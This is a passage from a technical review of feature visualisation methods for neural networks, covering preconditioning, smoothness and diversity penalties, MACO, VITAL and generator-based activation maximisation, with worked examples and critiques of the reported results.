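where F⁻¹ turns the strengths of the waves into pixels, z contains the numbers that the search adjusts, and s is a scale for each frequency. They choose s so that, for typical photographs, all frequencies have equal energy in z. Low frequencies are stronger in photographs, so they get a larger s. A similar transformation removes the correlations between the colour channels. In optimisation this is called preconditioning.

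A step on z changes each wave in the image s² times as much as an ordinary gradient step would. If s is inversely proportional to frequency, stripes that repeat every 2 pixels grow 100 times more slowly than stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski similarly divide each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency before the step.

Preconditioning does not change the set of optima, because every image x corresponds to one z with the same activation, and nearby images correspond to nearby values of z. The gradient also vanishes at the same images whether it is taken with respect to x or z, since s is never zero. This holds only if any penalty still applies to x. An L2 penalty on z, for example, would be a frequency penalty on x and would move the optimum.

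In practice the path the search takes still affects the picture, because it may lead to a different local maximum or the search may stop before reaching one. Olah and colleagues found that ordinary searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. A search that adds fine detail slowly may therefore stop before much noise has appeared. The researchers thought the preconditioned images looked much better but warned that differences in settings make a fair comparison difficult.

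The Fourier description reduces noise because the scale s is unequal across frequencies and slows the high ones. Without s, the Fourier transform is only a rotation of the pixel coordinates, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in pixel or Fourier coordinates. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) attributes the reduction in noise to the Fourier description itself, which is an incomplete explanation. A later method called MACO goes further than this scaling and fixes the strength of every frequency.

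### What smoothing can hide

Suppose a unit responds to both kinds of stripe, with a weight of 3 for the 2-pixel stripes and 1 for the 20-pixel stripes. Under L2, the fine stripes in the optimised image are three times as strong as the broad ones, matching the weights. Under total variation with β = 2, the broad stripes are about 14 times as strong as the fine ones. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects broad stripes, although it responds more strongly to fine ones.

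*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) criticises frequency penalties for this reason and notes that smoothing the gradient still lets fine patterns appear when the network consistently promotes them. Persistent noise can build up in the same way, so the advantage is only partial.

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the trade-off for inversion, where reconstructions can be compared with the original photograph. Strong regularisation made reconstructions from AlexNet's early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on deep layers. They also asked 13 people which of two reconstructions was easier to understand, using 25 photographs, four layers and three strengths of regularisation. People preferred at least weak regularisation to none at every layer, and strong regularisation for very deep layers. So at the early layers, regularisation that made images easier to understand also risked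 making them less accurate.

Baust and colleagues tested whether a second network could recognise images reconstructed from the first. They used one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the percentages show how often the second network's top answer was correct:

| Reconstructed from | Recognised by | Total variation | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed gradient and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
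| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 44.0% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 10.4% |

The extra smoothing removed most of the recognisable content in one direction and roughly doubled it in the other. No single amount of smoothing was best for both networks.

These results don't transfer directly to activation maximisation, which has no original image to recover. The evidence for activation maximisation is almost entirely visual. For example, *VITAL* (2025) varies the weights of total variation and L2 for neurons in ResNet50 and shows the effect in pictures. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* combines Fourier coordinates, robustness to shifts and a squared-difference penalty with a weight of 0.01, so its images don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

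Visual comparisons show that the number and arrangement of objects in an optimised image depend partly on the regulariser, so scrambled parts are weak evidence about how the network represents a whole animal. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures of whole classes contained recognisable but scrambled parts, which they took as a sign that the networks are highly tolerant of changes in pose and of hidden parts. But Nguyen and colleagues found that heavy smoothing often produced a single, blurry object in the centre. They used this finding to build a procedure that starts with heavy smoothing, relaxes it as the image grows, and then sharpens the centre. The resulting images had far fewer repeated fragments.

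### Smoothness in time series

In *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024) tried the same penalties on engine measurements, using a classifier that sorts series of 500 time points into two classes. They used an α-norm and a one-dimensional total variation, and added a second smoothness term, the average absolute difference between neighbouring points. They describe this term as acting on the series as a whole, but at β = 1 it is total variation divided by a constant. Their full method also blurs and clips the series and starts from a real one.

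The results were checked using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset, allowing for its spread and correlations. With the α-norm and total variation alone, the network's activations for the optimised series had distances of 3.9 and 3.5 for the two classes, within the range of the training data. The series themselves had distances of about 18 million and 8 million, while no training series exceeded 56. The version with extra smoothing that aimed for typical activations gave smoother curves, but at even greater distances, about 124 million and 56 million.

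These distances probably exaggerate the difference, because the measure gives heavy weight to small deviations in directions where real series hardly vary, and Schlegel and colleagues doubt that it suits raw series. Even so, the distances are no evidence that smoothness alone made the series realistic. An earlier frequency-based method came much closer, at about 23,800 and 54. Schlegel and colleagues caution that such realistic series may be misleading, since the network may have learned to recognise the classes by quite different patterns.

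## A similarity penalty that makes several optimised images differ

The penalties described so far act on one image at a time, and a single image can mislead even if it looks clean. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The ordinary search produced an image with two eyes and edges that curved downward, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. But other optimised images that excite the unit have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, so the unit seems to respond mostly to fur. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

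Repeating the search from new random images often gives the same result. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, show why with a model of a complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever they fall. The model cell's response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes, but it is slightly stronger at one position, and four of six searches ended there. Those four results can't distinguish the cell from a simple cell, which responds to the stripes in only one position.

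### The diversity term

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term, which penalises the similarity between them. At each step, the search runs all the images through the network and records the responses in one layer. If F_i(p) is the response of channel i at position p, each image has a Gram matrix with entries

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p).

An entry is large when channels i and j respond strongly in the same places. The idea comes from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The search then flattens each matrix into a list of numbers, vec(G), and computes the cosine similarity for every pair of images. For images x_1 to x_n, the objective is

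Σ_k a(x_k) − λ Σ_k Σ_l≠k cos(vec(G_k), vec(G_l)).

Gradient ascent changes all the images at once, so each one moves towards a higher activation and away from the others.

For example, suppose the layer has two channels and two positions, and each image produces the same responses at both positions:

| Image | Responses of channels 1 and 2 | Flattened Gram matrix | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
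| A | 2 and 1 | (8, 4, 4, 2) | 1 |
| B | 1 and 2 | (2, 4, 4, 8) | 0.64 |
| B, changed | 0 and 2 | (0, 0, 0, 8) | 0.2 |

The formula counts each pair twice, so changing B lowers the penalty from 1.28λ to 0.4λ. With λ = 5, the penalty falls by 4.4, so the change is worthwhile if it reduces the activation by less than 4.4.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall strength of the responses, so making an image fainter doesn't reduce the penalty. Moving the same object elsewhere in the image doesn't reduce it much either, because the Gram matrix adds up the responses over all positions. The diversity term is therefore good at finding different textures and objects, but it would probably miss the complex cell's tolerance for shifted stripes. Cadena and colleagues instead compare the preceding layer's responses position by position, so their method does count shifted stripes as different.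 Nguyen and colleagues ask how far apart two such images should be, and by which measure, but don't answer.

Another weakness of summing over pairs is that the penalty can be the same for two duplicated images as for four distinct ones. If four images form two pairs of duplicates with nothing in common between the pairs, their six similarities are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. Four images with a similarity of 1/3 in every pair have the same total. Cadena and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the distance between the two most similar images in the batch.

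### What the term revealed in GoogLeNet

For unit 97, in the same layer as the fur unit, the diversity term produced four different curved patterns. A unit in a later layer produced images of several kinds of ball. Another unit, 4e:55, produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

*Feature Visualization* warns that the similarity penalty can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make images differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, a person might want footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, but the optimised images did not separate the types of ball so neatly.

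A detail that appears in only one image of a batch is weak evidence about the unit, but a detail that appears in all of them is stronger evidence because the diversity term penalises whatever the images share. Another regulariser that acts on every image may still cause the shared detail, but the unit is the more likely cause if the detail disappears when the search maximises a different unit.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe 4e:55 as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things rather than to something animals and cars have in common. Their evidence is that its optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. They recommend looking at real images too, since these show how the network uses the unit in practice and may reveal a second kind of input that the optimised images missed.

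### Starting from groups of real images

Multifaceted feature visualisation, introduced by Nguyen and colleagues in 2016, gets its variety from real images instead of a penalty. They call each type of input that excites a unit a facet. For a class such as "bell pepper", the procedure takes about 1,300 training photographs and records the 4,096 activations that each produces in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It compresses these to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a two-dimensional map where similar photographs lie close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into ten groups. The procedure averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and uses the blurred result to start an ordinary search with total variation and jitter. For a hidden unit, it replaces the class photographs with the 1,000 images or image patches, from a set of 50,000 photographs, that excite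 the unit most.

The searches for "bell pepper" produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. Those for "grocery store" produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from the car park. The colours were more natural than in earlier work, probably because the starting image already had a plausible layout of colours. The facets did not differ noticeably in the first two layers, but they differed increasingly from the third layer on.

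Nothing in the objective keeps these images apart once the searches begin. Searches that started from photographs of stuffed or cut peppers produced images of whole ones. One search for the "ostrich" class started from a group of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes and still produced an ostrich. Any differences that remain are therefore better evidence about the unit than differences produced with a diversity term, which forces the images apart. But the starting image can still affect the result. For some of the "grocery store" images, the network's top class was "custard apple" or "fig", and "grocery store" came second.

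The number of images is also not evidence of how many things the unit responds to, because ten groups always give ten starting points. Nguyen and colleagues leave the true number of facets open.

A unit whose optimised images look alike may still respond to several kinds of object. Optimising for one hidden unit produced something like a turtle with goggles even when the search started from human faces or cars, yet the photographs that activate it include sharks, bells and trucks. The unit may respond to many things, one of which dominates the search, or it may respond to a shape they share, such as a round outline resembling goggles. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods of finding the pixels responsible, but neither showed which explanation is right.

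*Feature Visualization* finds that methods based on real images can separate facets more naturally than the diversity term, but may give less information about how a network will behave on different data.

### When different images show different preferences

A strong enough penalty makes the images differ for any unit. Suppose a unit has activation w·x, where w and every image x have length 1, so its only preferred image is w. A search optimises two images together and, for simplicity, penalises the cosine similarity of their pixels with weight λ. At the optimum, the two images lie at the same angle θ on opposite sides of w, and the objective is

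2 cos θ − λ cos 2θ.

The best angle is zero while λ is at most 0.5. Above that, cos θ = 1/(2λ), so the images separate. Now compare a unit with two preferred patterns at right angles, whose activation is the larger of w₁·x and w₂·x:

| λ | One preference: similarity | Activation | Two preferences: similarity | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.91 | −0.71 | 0.92 |
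| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0.87 |

At λ = 0.1, only the second unit's images differ. At λ = 0.55, both pairs differ and all four images keep more than 90% of the maximum activation. So different images with high activations don't prove that the unit has several preferences. Increasing λ from a small value is more informative, because it shows at what value the images separate and how much activation they lose.

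Cadena and colleagues ran this kind of test on VGG-19. They doubled λ repeatedly from 0.02 to 20.48 and, for each unit, kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. In one layer of 256 units, the penalty increased the distance between the two most similar images by a factor of 2 to 100. Units in a network with the same architecture but random weights allowed much less variety, so the penalty and architecture alone don't explain the result. The method also showed that many units in VGG-19's early layers tolerate shifts of a texture while almost none in ResNet-50's do, a difference that ordinary searches would have missed.

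The 90% threshold was chosen by looking at the images. Because it applies to an average, it can also hide a failure. Four images at 100% and one at 50% average 90%, although the fifth may show nothing that the unit prefers. Checking each image separately is safer. *Feature Visualization* doesn't give activations for the individual images in its batches, so readers can't tell from the pictures alone whether some of them activate the unit only weakly.

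Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained networks to predict how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to photographs. For each neuron, they then synthesised 20 images that differed as much as possible, while requiring each image to keep at least 85% of the best image's predicted response. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons' responses averaged about 75% of their response to the best image.

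Ding and colleagues also tested the one-preference explanation directly. In the example above, an image closer to w always excites the one-preference unit more. They made control images that were closer to the best image than any of the 20, either by changing the best image in random directions or by picking similar patches from photographs. The neurons responded to these only 55% and 63% as strongly, respectively, as to the 20 images. The optimised images had therefore changed in particular ways that the neurons tolerate, which a single preference of this simple kind cannot explain. Most of the tested neurons had optimised images that varied a lot, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

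Ding and colleagues then repeated the synthesis with a different measure of similarity and, separately, with a different network architecture. Each neuron's new images still resembled its original ones more than they resembled other neurons' images. This check is useful for any diversity term, because variety that appears under only one measure of similarity may come from that measure.

### Looking for real counterparts

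If an optimised image shows a genuine preference, real images like it should also excite the unit. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that excite a unit most, assuming that a polysemantic unit's different concepts will appear among them. A short list of regions may show only the strongest preference.

The size of the dataset matters too. Ding and colleagues searched more than 41 million crops of photographs, and only 0.006% reached the 85% level. The crops that did closely resembled the optimised images but were less varied. At that rate, a set of 50,000 images would contain about three matches. Failing to find a match in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that an optimised image is an artefact. Finding several good matches is fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

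Real counterparts still don't show whether a unit has several preferences or responds to one shared feature. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) address this by tracing which channels in the preceding layer drive the unit. They studied a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they estimated how much each preceding channel contributed, much as Yosinski and colleagues did for pixels, and averaged the results over the training photographs. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the 0.5 threshold below which they call a channel polysemantic.

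They then split the channel into two copies and removed from each the connections that mattered mainly for the other class. Across all the polysemantic channels they found in that layer, the first copy averaged 114% of the original activation for its own class and −9% for the other. Optimised images for the clock and cauliflower copies separated the two subjects better, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image.

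A low similarity shows that two classes excite a channel through different earlier channels. This could also happen with a single concept that comes in two forms, such as a dog's head seen from the left and from the right. Someone still has to look at the images and decide whether they show unrelated concepts.

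## Matching the statistics of real images

Norm and smoothness penalties rest on a researcher's guess about what photographs are like. Two later methods measure real photographs and make the optimised image match those measurements. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which sets each frequency in the optimised image to its average strength in natural images. *VITAL*, by Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, makes the optimised image produce activations inside the network that resemble those from a set of reference photographs.

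### Magnitude and phase

Fourier preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't limit them. Fel and colleagues used it to maximise each of the 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer (ViT), a classifier that processes an image as a grid of patches. On average, the resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images optimised for older networks such as VGG did not have this excess, and Fel and colleagues suspect that slowing the high frequencies no longer works in very deep models. Their method, MACO, therefore keeps the strength of every frequency fixed during optimisation.

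Each wave in the Fourier description of an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. The inverse transform F⁻¹ rebuilds the image from the two:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)).

For example, the four-pixel rows (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, −2) both have a magnitude of 4 at every frequency and differ only in phase. MACO sets the magnitude r to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phase φ. Fel and colleagues justify this with experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects, although the title of one study they cite calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process".

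Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the L2 norm. Parseval's theorem says that for an image with N pixels,

‖x‖² = (1/N) Σ r_k²,

where the sum runs over all frequencies k. The phases do not appear on the right, so no choice of φ can change the norm. Both four-pixel rows have a sum of squares of 4 × 4²/4 = 16. The total variation penalty with β = 2 is constant too, if the differences wrap around at the image's edges, because it is a weighted sum of the same r_k². Adding either penalty to MACO would therefore change nothing. Single pixels can still become extreme, as the 4 in the first row shows.

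MACO's constraint is hard, so there is no penalty weight λ to tune. But the constraint does not guarantee a natural image, since an image with natural magnitudes and random phases satisfies it perfectly and looks like cloudy noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a prediction, therefore overstates the constraint's effect when it claims that the result stays within the natural image distribution.

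A linear unit shows what the constraint costs. If the unit's weights have magnitudes |W_k| and phases θ_k, its activation is

a = (1/N) Σ r_k |W_k| cos(φ_k − θ_k),

which is highest when every φ_k equals θ_k. The optimised image takes its phases from the unit and its magnitudes from the photographs. Consider again the unit with a weight of 3 for 2-pixel stripes and 1 for 20-pixel stripes. If magnitudes in photographs are inversely proportional to frequency, MACO draws the broad stripes ten times as strongly as the fine ones, and it would draw exactly the same picture if the two weights were swapped.

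### The MACO algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Average the magnitudes r over a set of photographs. The result serves for every unit and every network.
2. Set each phase to a random angle between −π and π.
3. Build the image, add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and cut out a random crop, on average 25% of the image, which is resized to fit the network.
4. Move the phases along the gradient, φ ← φ + η ∂a/∂φ, and add the absolute gradient at each pixel to a running map α.
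5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 256 steps in all, then return the image and α.

The map α makes the image transparent wherever the gradient stayed small. Fel and colleagues added it because optimised images often contain repeated or unimportant elements. It is particularly needed in MACO, which must keep every wave at full strength. If a wave doesn't affect the unit's activation, its phase receives no gradient and keeps its random starting value, but the wave stays in the image. An L2 penalty would shrink such a wave towards zero.

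The random crops also loosen the constraint, because the norm and spectrum are fixed for the whole image but the network receives only part of it. The search can still distribute energy unevenly between parts.

### How MACO compares with earlier methods

Fel and colleagues proposed three measures. Plausibility is the distance between an optimised image and real images of the same class, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares optimised and real images as two whole distributions, using the features of a separate classifier. Transferability is the share of optimised images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The comparison used 500 classes and three networks, and excluded methods with a learned image generator, because a generator would improve the first two measures automatically. Plausibility and FID are distances,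 so lower is better:

| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier preconditioning | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| FID | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier preconditioning | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Transferability, average of six classifiers | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier preconditioning | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The improvement in FID is small. Transferability is the best evidence here that the images reflect the network. The magnitudes r are the same for every class, so a second classifier can't use them to distinguish an image of a shark from one of broccoli. The class information must have come from the phases, which the search adjusted by following the network's gradient.

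In an experiment on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another. They don't explain why the plausibility values in this experiment are on a different scale from those above.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| No transparency | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| No transparency or crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| No transparency, crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
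| Fourier with its ten transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without them | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Images that more closely resembled photographs generally activated the class unit less. Without transformations, MACO's FID was slightly worse than the Fourier method's, so the magnitude constraint does little to improve FID by itself. The two methods also used different transformations, so it is hard to tell what the constraint contributed to the full version of MACO.

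Görgün and colleagues later ran a more controlled comparison, giving the Fourier method the same crops, noise and other settings as MACO. They measured how often CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, matched the images to the right class name. For all five networks they tested, CLIP's accuracy was 1.7 to 2.6 times as high on the MACO images as on the Fourier images. The fixed magnitudes therefore make images more recognisable, though CLIP still classified at most 18% of the MACO images correctly.

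Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. They recruited 191 participants online and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance. The rest saw 57 photographs, each shown twice with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would excite a class unit more. One group also saw images made for that unit by the Fourier method, another saw MACO images with transparency, a third saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw only the photographs. Compared with the control group, the odds of a correct choice were twice as high for MACO with transparency and 2.5 times as high for MACO without it. The Fourier images did not significantly improve the odds.

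The study tested only class units, so a participant who recognised a llama in the optimised image could choose the photograph with more of the llama visible. No group received the class name alone, so the result shows that MACO images convey the class, but not that they reveal more about the network than the name would. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. An image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show that a network relies on an unnatural pattern.

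### Sort matching in VITAL

*VITAL* optimises an image to match the activation statistics of about 50 reference images, rather than to maximise the unit. For a class, the references are random training photographs with the right label. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that excite it most, with at most one from each photograph. The search starts from noise and changes the image until the activations in each channel of several layers have the same distribution as they do for the references.

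It compares the distributions by sorting. Suppose that a channel has four positions and there are two references:

| Image | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference B | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Optimised image | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Target for the optimised image | 1.5 | 0 | 8 | 2.5 |

Sorted from low to high, the references are (0, 1, 2, 9) and (0, 2, 3, 7), and their average is (0, 1.5, 2.5, 8). The lowest activation in the optimised image gets the lowest of these averaged values as its target, the next lowest gets the next, and so on. The loss is the average squared distance from the targets, here (2.5² + 1² + 2² + 2.5²)/4 = 4.375. Gradient descent on this loss raises the activation at position 3 and lowers the other three.

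The optimised image had three fairly strong responses, while the target has one very strong response and three weak ones. Sort matching penalises this difference, which discourages a motif from repeating across the picture. It also discourages activations well above those of real images, whereas ordinary activation maximisation rewards them. The full objective adds total variation and L2 penalties with small weights, and the search shifts the image at random between steps.

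Sorting discards where responses occur in the reference images, so the optimised image keeps its strongest response wherever it already was. Each channel also has its own targets, and the loss doesn't require two channels to respond in the same place. Only channels that detect whole arrangements can keep an animal's parts together. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in a Persian cat and a husky, which they attribute to the loss of local detail in distribution matching. They also say that all the methods they compared handle complicated spatial layouts poorly.

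### Weighting features by relevance

A hidden unit's reference patches also contain things the unit doesn't respond to. A unit that detects animal ears, for example, often has grass in its patches, and plain sort matching would reproduce the grass. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation A by its relevance R before sorting, so the search matches the distribution of A·R instead of A.

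Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the relevance R by starting from the unit's output and dividing it among the activations that contributed to it, one layer at a time. For example, suppose an ear channel and a grass channel both have an activation of 5, but their relevance to the ear unit is 0.9 and 0. The products are 4.5 and 0, so the loss pushes the optimised image towards containing ears but not grass. The loss doesn't penalise grass either, because grass in the optimised image would also have a relevance of 0.

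This is Görgün and colleagues' main argument that VITAL is faithful, and it addresses a real weakness of maximally activating examples. They support it with pictures but show no measurements for hidden units with and without the weights. In one example, two earlier channels were active on an animal's ears and on the background, but only the ears were relevant to the unit. Weighting by relevance removed irrelevant features from the optimised image. The argument also depends on relevance propagation identifying the right features.

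Görgün and colleagues say that, for class units, using relevance trades some readability for faithfulness. Their image for "agaric" showed a whole mushroom without relevance, but little remained when they added it except the cap and the colour of the spore print, which they take to be what the classifier uses. The class images in their main comparisons do not use relevance, so by their own account those images favour readability over faithfulness.

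### Scores and user studies

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of images that each classifier and CLIP assigned to the right class, with CLIP's score on real photographs for comparison:

| Network | MACO, same network | VITAL, same network | MACO, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
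| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 99.97% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The scores on the same network are weak evidence of faithfulness, because they nearly follow from the method. ResNet50 computes its class scores from the average activation of each channel in its last block. If VITAL matched the distributions in that block perfectly, its image would have the same channel averages as the reference images, and every class score would equal their average score. The published examples are close to this. ResNet50 assigned real tigers a probability of 86.3% for "tiger" and 13.6% for "tiger cat", and assigned the VITAL image 86.1% and 13.8%.

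CLIP is a more independent test of readability. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics but raises the class score directly, reached 100% on ResNet50 itself but only 29.9% with CLIP. MACO may be at a disadvantage in this table. In Fel and colleagues' tests, other classifiers correctly classified 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2, whereas here ResNet50 correctly classified only 29% of the images made for its own classes. The network versions and settings differ, and MACO seems sensitive to such differences.

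Görgün and colleagues compared optimised images for 90 hidden units in ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. The VITAL image excited the unit more than the photograph did in about 56% of comparisons, and the MACO image did in about 26%. MACO surprisingly did worse, even though it is designed to maximise the unit's activation and VITAL is not. Part of the reason may be MACO's crops and noise, since removing them more than doubled the class score in the FlexiViT experiment.

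The first user study had 58 participants and three tasks:

- Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images made by different methods matched a class name, for ten classes.
- They rated how well images for ten hidden units matched real image crops that excite those units.
- They described nine images in their own words, without being told the class. A language model then measured how similar each description was to the class name.

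VITAL did best in all three. In the rating tasks, it received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the description task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The description result is the most convincing because participants had only the image to work from. The task with hidden units favours VITAL because it builds its images to match crops like those the participants used as the standard, while MACO has no access to such crops.

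In a further study, 42 participants chose between two partly covered photographs that Fel and colleagues had used. For class units, 100% of answers were correct with both VITAL and DeepInversion, compared with 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. For hidden units, 95.2% were correct with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. The class-unit percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers. Görgün and colleagues report no control group, which matters because people can do well at this task by guessing. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, where the squares covering the photographs often hid only background, people who saw no optimised images were right 83% of the time.

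### What the references supply

VITAL's class images do not depend on the class unit, because the label only selects the reference images and the search matches them at layers before the class scores. If someone shuffled the last layer's weights so that the network classified tigers as ambulances, VITAL would still produce a tiger for the label "tiger". Ordinary activation maximisation would produce something else, because it follows the gradient of the class score.

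Görgün and colleagues varied the references for ResNet50, which gives some idea of how much they contribute:

| References | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 photographs of the class | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 photographs of the class | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs from the test set | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| With 5 photographs from other classes | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| With 10 from other classes | 99.8% | 56.2% |
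| With 20 from other classes | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The test-set result shows that VITAL doesn't need the network's training photographs. As the reference set included more photographs from other classes, the generated images became steadily less recognisable to CLIP, although the network and the unit stayed the same. With references chosen at random, the images lost their coherence. Görgün and colleagues also divided the photographs of three classes into ten groups each and made one image per group. The images differed in the same way as the groups, which they present as evidence that VITAL captures the variety within a class, but this is equally evidence that the references determine the content.

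The network does affect the optimised image, because the search compares images only through the network's own features. The search does not constrain anything that all the matched layers discard. The images for ViT-L-32 did not clearly show a scorpion or a water snake, although the references must have included plenty of both. But early layers discard very little. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, matching early layers alone reproduced colours and textures, so an optimised tiger would probably be orange even if the class score did not depend on colour.

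Hidden units have more influence, because their activations select the references and their relevance weights determine which features count. But relevance weighting can only filter what is already in the references. If all 50 patches for Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel came from dogs, for example, VITAL would probably miss the flowers that activation maximisation revealed. This removes one of the original reasons for building an input from scratch.

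MACO takes much less from its photographs. It uses only a single spectrum, which contains no information about the unit. Its images are harder to read, but the objects in them are better evidence about the network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, nevertheless list both methods among those whose regularisers distort the result.

Nguyen and colleagues' test with swapped colours would separate the two sources in VITAL. If the references were ordinary photographs, the loss would favour ordinary colours even though the classifier had learned the swapped ones, because ordinary colours reproduce the references' activations. Görgün and colleagues do not report such a test.

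## Norm penalties inside generative models

An image generator, which turns a list of numbers called a code into a picture, learns much more from photographs than MACO's single spectrum, including which colours, textures and shapes occur together. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, ran activation maximisation over the code instead of the pixels. With the generator G and the classifier both frozen, they searched for

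y* = argmax [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ],

where ‖y‖ is the length of the code and λ is 0.005.

Their generator, G, learned to reverse the first six layers of CaffeNet by rebuilding a photograph from the 4,096 activations those layers produce. Training rewarded G for staying close to the original in both pixels and network activations, and for producing pictures that another network could not distinguish from real photographs.

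Searching over the code changes every step. Let g be the gradient with respect to the pixels, and let the matrix J record how fast each pixel changes with each entry of the code. A small gradient step on the code changes the picture by about

ηJJᵀg,

whereas a step on the pixels changes it by ηg. The factor JJᵀ discards every part of g that the generator cannot draw. At most 4,096 independent directions remain, out of 154,587 for a CaffeNet input, and static in the other directions never reaches the picture.

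### Why a short code is not a faint picture

The pixel-space L2 penalty makes an image fainter by shrinking its pixel values. Reducing the norm of a code instead weakens the features in the picture it describes, because each entry is the response of one feature detector. The generator G will probably still draw that picture at normal contrast, because its training rewarded realistic images. Codes with very large norms are a bigger problem, because G was trained only on the codes of real photographs, and nothing in that training determines what it draws when an entry is far above the values that photographs produce.

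The penalty therefore favours codes that G can turn into typical images, but the shortest code, all zeros, is not the most typical. If the entries of real codes had an average square of 1, real codes would have a length of about √4096 = 64, and a code of zeros would be unlike any of them. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the penalty as a Gaussian prior on the code, which makes a code of zeros the most probable. That prior corresponds to penalising the squared length, while the 2016 formula uses the length itself. The small λ limits the harm, since the penalty on a code of length 64 would equal only 0.32 units of activation.

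Clipping the code may matter more than penalising its norm. Nguyen and colleagues measured the spread of each entry on real photographs and kept each entry between zero and three standard deviations, which improved the pictures substantially. This hard constraint treats every entry separately, so a code can still combine features that never occur together. A later version used a prior over codes, learned by another network, and added noise at each step, which gave more varied images.

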